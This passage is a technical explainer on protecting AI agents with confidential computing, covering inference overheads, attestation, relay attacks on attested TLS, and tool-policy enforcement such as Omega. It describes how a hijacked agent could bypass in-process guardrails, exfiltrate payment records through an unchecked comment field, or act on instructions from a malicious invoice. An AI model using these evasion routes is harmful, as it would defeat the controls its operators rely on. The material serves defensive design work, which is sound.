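NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack at nearly full speed. The measurements below don't test that claim.

### What confidential inference costs

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Models generate text in small pieces called tokens, which are unrelated to access tokens. Throughput is the number of text tokens a system produces per second.

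*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger overhead on the H100 than Chrapek and colleagues found a year earlier. Asad and Grunseid measured both the lowest and the highest overheads in the table, on the newer B200.

| Test | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
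| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s with Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 text tokens in and 2,048 out, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with Intel TDX | The same | About 3–4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |

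Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which differ from the table's figures because they divide the drop in throughput by the confidential throughput, while the table divides it by the normal throughput. They also found that users waited 22% longer for the first text token from Mistral and 28% longer from Qwen. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

Asad and Grunseid's wide range comes mainly from how the software communicates with the GPU. On one B200, sending a command took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B, the software sent about 185 commands to generate the next text token for a batch of eight requests. The extra time per step was therefore:

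185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, almost exactly as predicted, and throughput fell by a third. The encryption itself used very little processor time. In a synthetic test, bundling commands avoided most of the slowdown. Confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the software sent its commands separately, but only 4% longer when it bundled them.

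The 34–39% loss had a related cause. The serving software, SGLang, normally copies each finished text token back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode forced the GPU to wait for the copy. After software patches removed the wait, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, ran within about 1% of its normal speed in most tests.

Even with tuned software, an agent may lose more performance than the lowest figures suggest. The compliance agent reads long payment records and often produces only a short tool call, whereas the 1.5% result comes from a workload with twice as much output as input. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 14% when MiniMax produced only 256 text tokens. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading a prompt, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

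Longer prompts can make this worse. In a separate test on four B200s with 256-token answers, MiniMax's loss grew from 9% with 4,000 text tokens of input to 14.5% with 32,000. But Qwen3.5-397B's loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range, with the work divided so that the GPUs exchanged less data. The company should test its planned model and settings on prompts like the agent's.

For light use, running the model without a GPU may be cheapest. Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX when it handled few requests at once, but the CPU's advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. One payroll department is unlikely to need that many, so a CPU may be the cheaper choice if a small model is good enough for the work.

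### What is inside the boundary

Suppose the model provider lets the company run its model on a GPU attached to the agent's confidential VM. The March review then divides as follows:

| Part of the review | Location | What the cloud operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, conversation state and payment records in use | Inside, in encrypted memory | See when the agent uses memory and which pages |
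| Access tokens and private keys | Inside, in encrypted memory | The same |
| Model weights and the model's working data | Inside, in protected GPU memory | See when the GPU is working |
| Saved notes and files | Outside, on disk | Delete them or replace them, and read them if the agent has not encrypted them |
| Network traffic | Outside | Block it and see its destination, timing and size |
| The payment database, fraud-scoring tool and document agent | Outside | Whatever their own protection allows |
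| Availability | Outside | Stop the agent at any time |

The administrator can no longer get the agent's credentials by copying its memory, even if he gains more control of the hypervisor. A crash dump made by the host does not expose them either. The payment records, however, are protected only while they stay in the agent's memory. Once the agent sends some of them to the fraud-scoring tool, the confidentiality of those records depends on the connection and on whoever runs the tool.

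The boundary also protects the model's weights, but only from the cloud operator. The company administers the VM, so it may be able to copy the weights unless the model provider adds another control. If the provider instead runs the model on its own servers, the weights stay there, but the prompts have to leave the agent's VM. The prompts then need to travel over an encrypted connection to another TEE to stay protected from the operator of those servers.

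### Old copies of saved memory

SEV-SNP's guarantee against replay covers the VM's memory but not its disk. AMD recommends encrypting the disk separately. Encryption stops the operator from reading the agent's notes, but not from replacing the entire disk with last week's copy. The copy will decrypt correctly because it was encrypted with the same key.

Rollback is a particular problem for agents because their saved notes influence what they do next. Suppose the compliance agent records on Tuesday that a payee failed the fraud check. On Wednesday, the operator shuts down the VM, restores Monday's disk and starts the agent again. The code is unchanged, so it still passes attestation, but the agent has no record of the failed check. The operator could also restore a permission the company had removed this way, or reset the agent's count of payments against a daily limit. If he started two agents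 from one copy, neither would have a record of the other's payments.

To detect that the operator has restored an old copy of its notes, the agent needs a record that he can't roll back. A hash or signature stored with the notes isn't enough, because he can restore the old one too. The company could, for example, keep a counter on its own server. Each time the agent saves its notes, it includes the next number in the encrypted copy and then raises the counter to match. When it restarts, it gets the current number from the server over an authenticated connection and rejects any copy with a lower one.

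The agent should save its notes first, then raise the counter, and only then act on the new information. A crash after raising the counter but before saving would make its newest copy look out of date. If the agent acted before raising the counter, the operator could stop it before the counter changed and restore the previous copy. This protection makes the agent depend on another server, so the company may want to use it only for notes that affect permissions, payments or safety checks.

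Forough and colleagues list nine security goals for confidential agents, but none explicitly covers the freshness of an agent's memory. Their goal for memory is confidentiality, and their freshness goal covers attestation evidence, delegated permissions and returned results.

### Flawed code inside a confidential VM

A confidential VM protects whatever program it runs, including a bad one. If a programmer mistakenly lets the compliance agent read every department's payments, SEV-SNP will keep the operator from interfering with the agent but won't stop the agent from reading them. If the VM's operating system has a security flaw, an attacker can exploit it through a malicious file, just as on an ordinary server.

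AMD's SEV-SNP provides some separation inside the VM through four privilege levels. A small security module at the highest level can keep keys in memory that the VM's own operating system cannot read. An attacker who takes over the operating system cannot copy those keys but may still be able to ask the module to use them, as with the hardware security modules described earlier.

The company also has to send the agent's keys to the VM after the VM has started, once it has evidence that the VM is confidential and is running the expected code. It cannot include them in the VM's starting image, because the hypervisor loads that image and can read it.

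## Giving keys and credentials only to agents that prove what they run

The compliance agent's confidential VM starts without secrets, so the agent cannot open the payment database or decrypt its saved notes until it receives a key. Before sending the key, the company can use remote attestation to check that the program requesting it is the company's own agent and is running in a genuine TEE. A zero-trust system can refuse to issue credentials without that evidence.

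Most of the vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (IETF RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It defines roles, and one machine may have several.

| Role | Task | In the March review |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The agent's confidential VM |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A service the company runs |
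| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key broker or credential issuer |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence | AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The team that builds the agent's software |

### The exchange in order

Suppose the agent needs a 15-minute credential for the payment database.

1. The agent's VM generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory.
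2. The VM contacts the credential issuer, which replies with a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. The VM asks the AMD Secure Processor for an attestation report. It supplies the nonce and a hash of its public key, which the processor copies into the report.
4. The Secure Processor adds the VM's measurement and the versions of the chip's firmware, then signs the report. Its signing key derives from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.
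5. The issuer forwards the report to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates, then checks the nonce, the firmware versions and the measurement.
6. The verifier returns a signed result. If the issuer's own policy also allows the request, it issues a credential that works only with the private key from step 1.

Neither an eavesdropper nor the cloud operator can use the credential, because neither has the private key.

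Each part of the report blocks a different attack:

| Part of the report | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Replaying an old report from before the VM changed |
| Measurement | Running a modified agent or a different program |
| Firmware versions | Running the agent on firmware with known flaws |
| Hash of the public key | Substituting the attacker's key, so that the credential works for him |
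| Signature and AMD's certificates | Imitating a confidential VM in ordinary software |

A timestamp could replace the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock of their own. Those TEEs would get the time from the host, which the company is trying not to trust.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that AMD's firmware copies the key hash into the report without interpreting it. The signature therefore doesn't show that the VM generated the key properly or that nobody else has a copy. Both depend on the software the measurement identifies and on a good source of random numbers. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

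The measurement also doesn't identify a particular VM. An attacker who obtains the agent's image could rent a confidential VM, start an exact copy and get a genuine report with the expected measurement. The attacker could not read the copy's memory, but could choose its inputs and saved files. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The issuer should also check that the VM belongs to the company deploying the agent.

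### Confidential Containers and its key broker

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that applies this exchange to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It runs each pod, a small group of containers that run together, in its own confidential VM. The project's server-side software, Trustee, has three services. The Key Broker Service releases secrets, the Attestation Service checks evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the expected measurements. Using RFC 9334's terms, the project compares the Key Broker Service to a relying party and describes the Attestation Service as a verifier.

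*Attestation with Trustee* describes two further components inside the VM. The Attestation Agent, which contains no language model despite its name, collects the hardware evidence, and the Confidential Data Hub requests the secrets.

Suppose the model provider sends its encrypted model to the company's VM. According to NVIDIA, the Attestation Agent first collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the key broker. The key broker passes it to the Attestation Service, which may call NVIDIA's own service to check the GPU evidence. If all the evidence passes, the key broker returns a token, which the Attestation Agent uses to request the model's decryption key. The key broker delivers the key to the Confidential Data Hub, and the container decrypts the model inside protected memory.

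Trustee applies two policies. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) explains that the Attestation Service decides whether the evidence is acceptable, while the key broker decides whether to release the requested secret. The compliance agent could therefore pass attestation and still be refused the key to another department's files. NVIDIA notes that Trustee by default denies requests from clients that have not presented valid evidence. This follows the zero-trust rule of denying access by default and adds hardware evidence to the conditions for granting it.

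According to Confidential Containers, Trustee typically operates on behalf of the VM's owner. If the cloud operator ran it instead, the operator could release the company's keys to any program, and the company would have to trust the operator again.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver a verifier's result. In the background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to the verifier and receives the result. In the passport model, the attester receives the result and can show it to several relying parties. Trustee combines the two, since its key broker consults the verifier and then gives the VM a token to present with later requests. Reusing a result saves work, but it also delays the response to any problem found with the VM after the result was issued.

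A key broker can release almost any secret, including a conventional API key. Attestation controls who receives that key, but anyone who later copies it can use it without attestation. The model's decryption key has to last as long as the encrypted file, but for access to the payment database, the company should issue a short-lived credential bound to the agent's key.

### SPIRE identities backed by hardware

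On an ordinary server, SPIRE's node agent relies on an operating system that the cloud operator can control. The company can avoid this by running the node agent inside the confidential VM and configuring the SPIRE server to require hardware evidence before it trusts the node agent.

SPIRE can accommodate this because it checks machines through plugins, which developers can replace or extend. *Interoperable node integrity verification for confidential machines based on AMD SEV-SNP* (Pontes, Silva and Melo, 2023) proposed an extension that combines zero trust with SEV-SNP attestation. ControlPlane (2023) published a modified copy of SPIRE that adds the SEV-SNP measurement to the properties it records about a machine. An administrator could then register the compliance agent's identity for machines with a particular measurement. ControlPlane built this on SPIRE's existing plugin for identifying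 Amazon cloud machines, so the server can check both which machine is asking and what software it started.

The payment database still receives only an identity document and relies on the SPIRE server to have made these checks. The All Systems Go! conference talk *Removing Cloud Providers From the Zero Trust Equation* proposes including hardware information when SPIRE generates the document, so that recipients can check that information themselves. This would suit a database that accepts identities from several companies, some of which may not use confidential VMs.

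Inside the VM, the node agent still relies on the operating system to identify the calling program. The cloud operator no longer controls that operating system, but an attacker who breaks into it through a software flaw could obtain the compliance agent's identity.

### Relay attacks

If the credential issuer checks the nonce and the measurement but ignores the public key, a rogue administrator can get a database credential for his own program on an ordinary server. He requests the credential, receives a nonce and forwards it to the real compliance agent, which returns a genuine report. He then presents that report as his own. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes this relay attack, which passes off one machine's evidence as another's, from a replay attack, which reuses old evidence from the same machine.

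A fresh nonce doesn't help, because the real agent signed the report a moment ago. *TEE Anchor (2026)* therefore describes designs that bind evidence only to a nonce as weak. If the report includes the key hash, the issuer can bind the credential to the real agent's key, so the administrator can't use the credential he receives.

The same problem arises when the compliance agent sends payroll records to a language model in another TEE. The agent needs to know that its encrypted connection ends inside that TEE and not at a server in front of it. Attested TLS protocols combine attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security (2018)* described an early design that put the evidence in the server's certificate to minimise changes to existing TLS software.

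A certificate key usually serves for many connections, which creates a weakness. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe an attacker who has copied the server's private key. He accepts the agent's connection himself, shows it the genuine evidence for that key and reads the payroll records. He then passes the request to the real server and returns its answer, so the agent notices nothing wrong. How long he can continue depends on the key to which the design binds the evidence:

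| Key the evidence vouches for | Examples | How long a stolen key is useful |
|---|---|---|
| A long-lived certificate key | Attestation added to an ordinary TLS certificate | While the key and its certificate remain valid |
| A key the service replaces periodically | Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Alibaba's confidential model service | Until the next replacement |
| A temporary key for one connection | TLS+RA, TLSLatch | That connection only |

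Some designs replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, which creates a different weakness. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft. The agent learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different machine. According to Sardar's guidelines, the attacker needs the attestation key of only one machine anywhere in the world. A later section covers how researchers have extracted such keys.

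The simplest protection against diversion is to check an ordinary certificate as well as the attestation evidence. Gu and colleagues recommend using a separate key for each, so that stealing one key doesn't defeat both checks. *TEE Anchor* adds an endorsement from the organisation that operates the machine. Evidence signed with an attestation key leaked from another organisation's server would then fail the check.

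### Binding evidence to the connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found relay attacks even after fixing diversion. They studied intra-handshake attestation, in which the server sends its evidence during the TLS handshake that sets up the connection. They used ProVerif, a tool for analysing security protocols, to test seven ways to bind the evidence, including nonces, the server's public key and combinations of these. None tied the evidence to the key that later encrypts the application's data. The attacks require a private key leaked from the software in the TEE, but not physical access to the machine.

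Sardar and colleagues reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. It received a public identifier, CVE-2026-33697, in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists four affected implementations: Cocos AI's own, Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. Those who wrote the draft standard withdrew it in July. In September, Sardar and colleagues said that Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable. Their account is an individual IETF draft by the people who found the flaw, but the European conference ESORICS accepted the underlying analysis after peer review.

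They recommend attesting after the handshake. Once the connection is established, the agent and the server can each derive the same value from the connection's secret keys, and the TEE includes this value in its evidence. A relaying attacker has separate connections to the agent and the real server, which produce different values, so evidence made for one fails on the other. Sardar wrote in April 2026 that he knew of no attacks on this method, although work on a formal proof was still under way.

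TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, binds the evidence to the public half of the server's temporary key and holds back the agent's data until the evidence is verified. A small program inside the TEE attests only to temporary keys that belong to the server's own active connections. In tests, TLSLatch completed 1 KB requests in 57–66% less time than a design that wraps one encrypted connection inside another.

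The two groups appear to disagree about whether the binding must include a secret shared by both ends. Sardar and colleagues argue that it must, whereas TLSLatch uses only public data. Gu and colleagues give a written proof that a copied certificate key is not enough to defeat TLSLatch, because the attacker still lacks the private half of the temporary key. The proof assumes that the server's TLS software, its operating system and the program that vouches for keys all work correctly, and it excludes shortened handshakes that resume an earlier connection. Post-handshake attestation is the more cautious choice until outsiders have tested TLSLatch.

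Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw lies in how attested TLS protocols bind evidence, not in the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, but the published attacks support this claim. A key broker can avoid part of the problem by encrypting each secret to the attested public key. An attacker who relays the connection then gets only ciphertext, unless they also have the private key.

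In much of this research, the TEE is the server, and Sardar and colleagues make no claims about other arrangements. But an agent asking for a credential is usually the client. *PRA-TLS (2026)* covers attesting a client application. Its formal analysis found that a malicious client could not succeed by forwarding the request to another legitimate machine and presenting that machine's evidence.

### Fresh evidence of an old measurement

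A nonce shows that the report is new, but the report can still contain older values. The AMD Secure Processor calculates the launch measurement when the VM starts and puts the same value in every later report.

Suppose the compliance agent starts at 9:00. At 10:00, an attacker starts running his own code inside the VM by sending an invoice that exploits a flaw in the agent's file-reading library. The issuer asks for new evidence at 10:30. The report contains the new nonce, a valid signature and the same measurement as before, so the issuer renews the agent's credential. The measurement establishes "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it, so it would not have revealed the flaw at 9:00 either.

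New evidence can still reveal that the operator has restarted the VM with different software or moved it to a machine with older firmware. An agent can also fail its next check when nothing about the VM has changed. For example, if the company has discovered a serious flaw in this version of the agent since the last appraisal, it can remove that version from the list of acceptable measurements.

The launch measurement may also leave out the agent. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which the first program measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure an application. If the hardware measures only the VM's starting firmware and the chain stops there, the operator could replace the agent without changing the measurement.

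Runtime measurements extend the chain to programs that start later. They use a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Each time the VM is about to run a new program, it hashes the program's file and updates the register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the file)

The VM also keeps a list of the files. The verifier repeats the calculation from the list and checks that the result matches the signed value. If an attacker downloads malware and starts it as a new program, an unfamiliar hash appears in the list, and the attacker cannot remove that hash later without causing a mismatch.

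Intel TDX has registers for this purpose. SEV-SNP does not, so its VMs typically use a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip described earlier. Google Cloud's *Access vTPMs and attestation information in Confidential GKE Nodes* describes how to give containers access to both virtual TPMs and hardware attestation. If the hypervisor provides the virtual TPM, the company has to trust the operator for the runtime measurements. Running the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than the operating system, avoids this.

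Runtime measurements would not necessarily reveal the malicious invoice. An attacker can alter a program already in memory without starting a new file, and an attacker who controls the operating system can stop it from recording further measurements. An instruction that reaches the language model through its context window does not appear in these measurements either.

Agents that write their own code are also harder to verify. The compliance agent might write and run a short script to add up March payments. Each new script has a different hash, so a verifier that accepts only known hashes would reject an agent that is working normally, while one that accepts unknown hashes would also accept an attacker's script. The company could run such scripts in a separate VM that has no credentials, and measure only the fixed software in the main VM.

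### How long an untrusted agent keeps access

Many issuers will reuse an attestation result instead of asking for new evidence each time. Write *A* for how long the issuer reuses a result and *L* for the lifetime of each credential. If the platform becomes untrusted just after the verifier approves it, the longest it can keep access without revocation is:

*W* = *A* + *L*

If *A* is 60 minutes and *L* is 15, an agent can keep access for nearly 75 minutes after losing approval. Suppose the verifier approves the agent at 9:00, and moments later the company learns of a serious flaw and withdraws its approval of that version. The issuer continues to use the old result until 10:00. Just before then, the agent obtains one last credential, which works until almost 10:15.

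| Policy | Longest access after approval ends |
|---|---|
| Reuse results for 60 minutes, 15-minute credentials | 75 minutes |
| Reuse results for 60 minutes, 5-minute credentials | 65 minutes |
| Reuse results for 15 minutes, 15-minute credentials | 30 minutes |
| Reuse results for 60 minutes, no credential outlasts its result | 60 minutes |
| New evidence at every renewal, 15-minute credentials | About 15 minutes |

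In this example, shortening the credentials' lifetime cuts the delay by only ten minutes, because most of the delay comes from the reused result. Requiring new evidence at every renewal cuts it by an hour, but for 1,000 agents it raises the number of appraisals from 1,000 to about 4,000 an hour.

Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to allow continued use once an attestation result is no longer fresh. The issuer can easily follow this advice by setting each credential to expire no later than the result it is based on.

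If the company is equally likely to withdraw approval at any point in the reuse period, the average delay is *A*/2 + *L*, or 45 minutes in the original example. This still assumes that the agent gets its last credential at the latest possible moment, as a hijacker would try to do. An ordinary agent on a fixed schedule would often lose access sooner.

Each extra stage can lengthen the delay. If the issuer uses a 60-minute-old result to issue a one-hour SPIRE certificate, and the agent later exchanges that certificate for a 15-minute token, the delay can total 60 + 60 + 15 = 135 minutes. An open connection can extend it further because, as Gu and colleagues note, later requests on an approved connection do not refresh its attestation. The payment database should therefore close the connection when the credential expires.

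The formula applies only when the next appraisal would fail. The attacker who exploited the invoice reader would pass every launch-measurement check, so requesting new evidence every 15 minutes would never remove him. The formula also measures time from when the company withdraws its approval, which excludes any time it took to discover the problem.

### Keeping the expected measurements up to date

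A cryptographic hash changes when even one byte of the software changes, so any security patch to the agent, its libraries or its operating system can produce a new measurement. The company has to calculate that measurement and add it to the verifier's list before deploying the patch, or the updated agents will get no credentials.

Both versions have to pass attestation while the company replaces its running agents. Afterwards, the company has to delete the old measurement from the list. Otherwise, the cloud operator could start last month's version, with its known flaw, and it would still pass. This step is easy to forget because leaving an old value on the list doesn't stop anything from working.

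The number of reference values can grow quickly. If one launch measurement covers two possible firmware versions, three kernels and four versions of the agent, the company needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 values. If the hardware or software reports each layer separately, the company needs only 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Firmware is even easier to check when the report includes a version number, because the verifier can accept any version above a minimum.

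The company could instead accept any version that carries its digital signature. The list then needs less maintenance, but anyone who steals the signing key can approve their own software. Old signed versions also remain acceptable unless the company blocks them.

The compliance agent's behavior depends on its standing instructions, list of tools and model as well as its code. If the company puts these in the measured image, even a small change to the instructions requires a new reference value. If the agent downloads them after starting, the launch measurement does not reflect their contents. A practical compromise is to have the measured code check each downloaded file's signature before using the file.

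Forough and colleagues note that attestation evidence is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret it. This matters when the model provider decides whether to release its model to a VM that the company built, because a hash alone does not show whether the VM's software could copy the model out. If the company publishes the source code and makes the build reproducible, the provider can inspect the code, build it and check that it gets the same hash.

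### When the verifier is unavailable or compromised

When the verifier is down, agents can't be appraised again, but they can keep working for a while if the issuer reuses old results. With 15-minute credentials and a 60-minute reuse period, an agent that passed just before the failure could keep renewing its credential for an hour and then work for up to 15 minutes more. If every renewal requires new evidence, the same agent stops within 15 minutes. If it normally renews halfway through a credential's life, it may have only about seven and a half minutes left when the verifier fails. Reusing results therefore helps good agents keep working through an outage, but it also delays the removal of bad ones.

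If the issuer skips attestation during an outage so that agents can keep working, an attacker could get credentials for any program by taking the verifier offline. Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party treat an attester as non-compliant until an authentic attestation result arrives. Running several copies of the verifier is a safer way to keep agents working than skipping attestation.

A compromised verifier is worse, because the attacker doesn't need to defeat AMD's hardware. He can add his own program's measurement to the list of reference values, run the program in a genuine confidential VM and receive the compliance agent's credentials. He may not need the VM if he can sign false results directly. Sardar's guidelines therefore count the verifier as part of the relying party's trusted computing base. The key broker needs at least as much protection, since an attacker who controls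 it can take the secrets without any attestation. The company should require a second person to approve changes to the reference values.

The company can run the verifier in its own confidential VM and attest it too. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement, where the relying party checks the verifier's evidence before accepting its results. This makes it harder for the operator of the verifier's machine to tamper with the verifier. Somebody still has to perform the first check and store the expected measurement for it, which the company could do with a small program on a machine it controls.

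Adding verifiers doesn't necessarily make the system more secure. Sardar argues that it enlarges the trusted computing base and that one broken verifier breaks the whole system. This is true when each verifier checks a different component, such as when the company's service checks the processor and NVIDIA's checks the GPU, because a false approval of either could expose the payment records. If two independent verifiers must both approve the same evidence, an attacker has to compromise both, but a failure of either one stops the agent from renewing its credentials.

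## Enforcing tool policy inside the protected environment

The token for the March review limits the compliance agent to one department's payments, but it doesn't control what the agent does with those records. The agent could send them to the fraud-scoring tool, as the company intends, or to a stranger's server. To control this, the company needs a policy enforcement point on the agent's outgoing calls as well as one in front of the database.

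*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adapts NIST's design by placing the enforcement point between the agent and every tool, so that an agent with lawful access to data can still be stopped from sending a message or moving money. The enforcement point can allow a call, refuse it, or pass it to a person for review if it is permitted but has serious consequences.

### Where to put the enforcement point

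The simplest place to enforce tool policy is the agent's own process, where a few lines of code can check each tool call before sending it. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent's invoice reader can run code in the same process and skip the check. Moving the whole process into a TEE doesn't help, because the attacker's code is then inside the TEE too.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe this risk in their own system, which lets a developer prove that a particular safety filter ran. The filter and the developer's private agent share one TEE, but the measurement covers only the filter, so an agent that could run commands inside the TEE might bypass the filter without changing the measurement. They suggest limiting the developer's part to prompts, which cannot run as code, but that would not suit a compliance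 agent that writes its own scripts.

Tool policy can also be enforced on the host machine. *AgentBound* (2025) puts each MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, in a container that starts with no privileges and gets access only to the files and network addresses on a declared list. The agent's process cannot edit that list, but the cloud operator can. A check on the host also has to read each call to decide whether to allow it, which would expose the payment records to the operator again.

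| Location of the check | Can the cloud operator change it? | Can a compromised agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's process on an ordinary server | Yes | Yes |
| Host, outside the agent's VM | Yes | No |
| Agent's process inside a TEE | No | Yes |
| Inside the TEE, at a higher privilege level than the agent | No | No |
| Gateway on the company's own servers | No | No |

A gateway on the company's own servers is a reasonable alternative to a check inside the TEE. *Mandato* (2026) describes an MCP proxy that could serve as this gateway. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's workload identity, so the agent cannot bypass the proxy.

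However, a gateway has less information about the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a gateway can apply rules about resources and tokens but may not be able to interpret a task the user described in ordinary language. A check in the program that coordinates the agent's steps can examine the task, each step and any sub-agents. It can also cover calls between agents in the same VM, which never reach a gateway.

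The same work recommends several layers of checks, ending with one by the service that carries out the operation. The payment database should therefore keep checking the agent's token, whatever other checks run inside the agent's VM.

### Omega's three privilege levels

In a December 2025 paper, Bodea and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Lisbon present Omega, a system that puts the enforcement point inside the TEE. Omega divides one confidential VM using three of SEV-SNP's four privilege levels.

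| Level | Software | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Measures the other software as it starts and sets each level's access to memory |
| 1 | Trusted Agent Platform and agent orchestrator | Control the network, disk and GPU, run the agents and enforce policy |
| 2 (lowest) | Agents and the language model | Do the work |

The processor enforces these levels through the Reverse Map Table, which records, for each page, the VM that owns it and the access each level has. In this design, an attacker who fully controls the compliance agent still cannot read or change the policy engine's memory.

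Each agent runs in a sandbox called a trustlet, which has its own memory and no direct access to the network or disk. When the compliance agent wants a fraud score, the call goes as follows:

1. The agent sends its prompt to the orchestrator, which passes it to the language model.
2. The model's reply proposes a call to the fraud-scoring tool. The agent puts this into an MCP message and hands it to the orchestrator.
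3. The policy engine, which is part of the orchestrator, extracts the destination, function and arguments from the message and checks them against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the call, the platform sends it to the tool. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try something else.
5. The orchestrator logs the call and the decision.

Messages to other agents also go through the orchestrator. If the document agent runs in the same VM, the message travels through shared memory and never reaches the network.

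Omega's policies cover calls to tools and agents, but not what the model writes. Bodea and colleagues reason that even if the model produces an unwanted plan, the plan takes effect only through one of these calls.

Putting many agents in one VM weakens the isolation between them. All trustlets run at the same privilege level, so only the platform's software keeps the compliance agent out of the document agent's memory. A serious flaw in the platform or the orchestrator could expose every agent in the VM, whereas separate confidential VMs would confine the damage to one agent. The orchestrator also has to parse messages from untrusted agents, which is a common source of such flaws.

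### A rule for the fraud-scoring tool

Omega's policies consist of conditions combined with "and", "or" and "not". A compiler translates them into rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine.

Suppose the department has 40 payments to check in March. In Omega's notation, the rule for the fraud-scoring tool could be:

```
servers_allowlist := ["fraud-scoring"]
p :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, servers_allowlist)
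     ∧ functionIs("score_payment")
     ∧ le(numCalls("score_payment"), 40)
```

The rule allows a call only if it goes to the listed server, uses the function `score_payment`, and is among the first 40 such calls. Bodea and colleagues use a rule of the same form with a limit of 1 to allow a single purchase, so the count must include the call being checked.

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
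| First `score_payment` on the fraud-scoring server | Allowed | All the conditions hold |
| `score_payment` on a server named in a malicious invoice | Refused | Wrong destination |
| `delete_history` on the fraud-scoring server | Refused | Wrong function |
| 41st `score_payment` | Refused | Over the limit |
| Second `score_payment`, with the whole department's bank details in the comment field | Allowed | The rule doesn't check arguments |

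The company can close the gap in the last row by adding conditions on the arguments. Omega can compare an argument with a list or a limit, check its type, or match it against a text pattern. The rule could therefore require an eight-digit payment number and an empty comment field.

The company also needs rules for the payment database and the document agent, because Omega blocks any tool that the policy does not explicitly allow. A rule can require the user's confirmation for sensitive actions.

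A typo can make a rule useless. In the paper's example of a purchase limit, one condition names the function `buy_item`, but the next counts calls to `but_item`. That function presumably doesn't exist, so the limit might never apply. The compiler checks that conditions are well formed, but this may not catch a misspelled name.

The agent's developer can leave a value in a rule, such as the limit of 40, blank for the user to fill in with each request, but a careless user could enter 4,000. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) describes a scheme in which the data's owner sets the maximum and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow it. With a similar restriction on the blanks, the payroll officer could lower the limit to 20 but not raise it above 40.

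### Rules about earlier calls

Some tool calls are harmless alone but can be harmful after certain other calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes checks on single calls from checks on the history of calls. Omega's call counter is a simple check on history. The company could use it to block the agent from sending email once the number of payment database reads is above zero.

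This would also block a harmless email asking the officer a question, because the policy engine cannot determine whether the email contains payment records. None of Omega's published conditions tracks a value from one call to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* cites VIGIL, a system that checks both the order of events and the flow of values between tool calls.

Even a rule that removes data before the agent receives it may not keep the data secret. In four final answers from Millstone's tests, the model reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered the agent's context. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed something about the hidden data. The same could happen at a company that hides salaries but lets the agent count employees earning above any chosen amount.

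### Attesting only what has changed

The company also needs evidence that Omega enforced the right policy. Attesting the VM at startup doesn't provide this, because Omega loads the agents, models and policies later. Repeating every measurement for each action would be slow, so Bodea and colleagues developed differential attestation, which reuses earlier measurements and adds only what is new:

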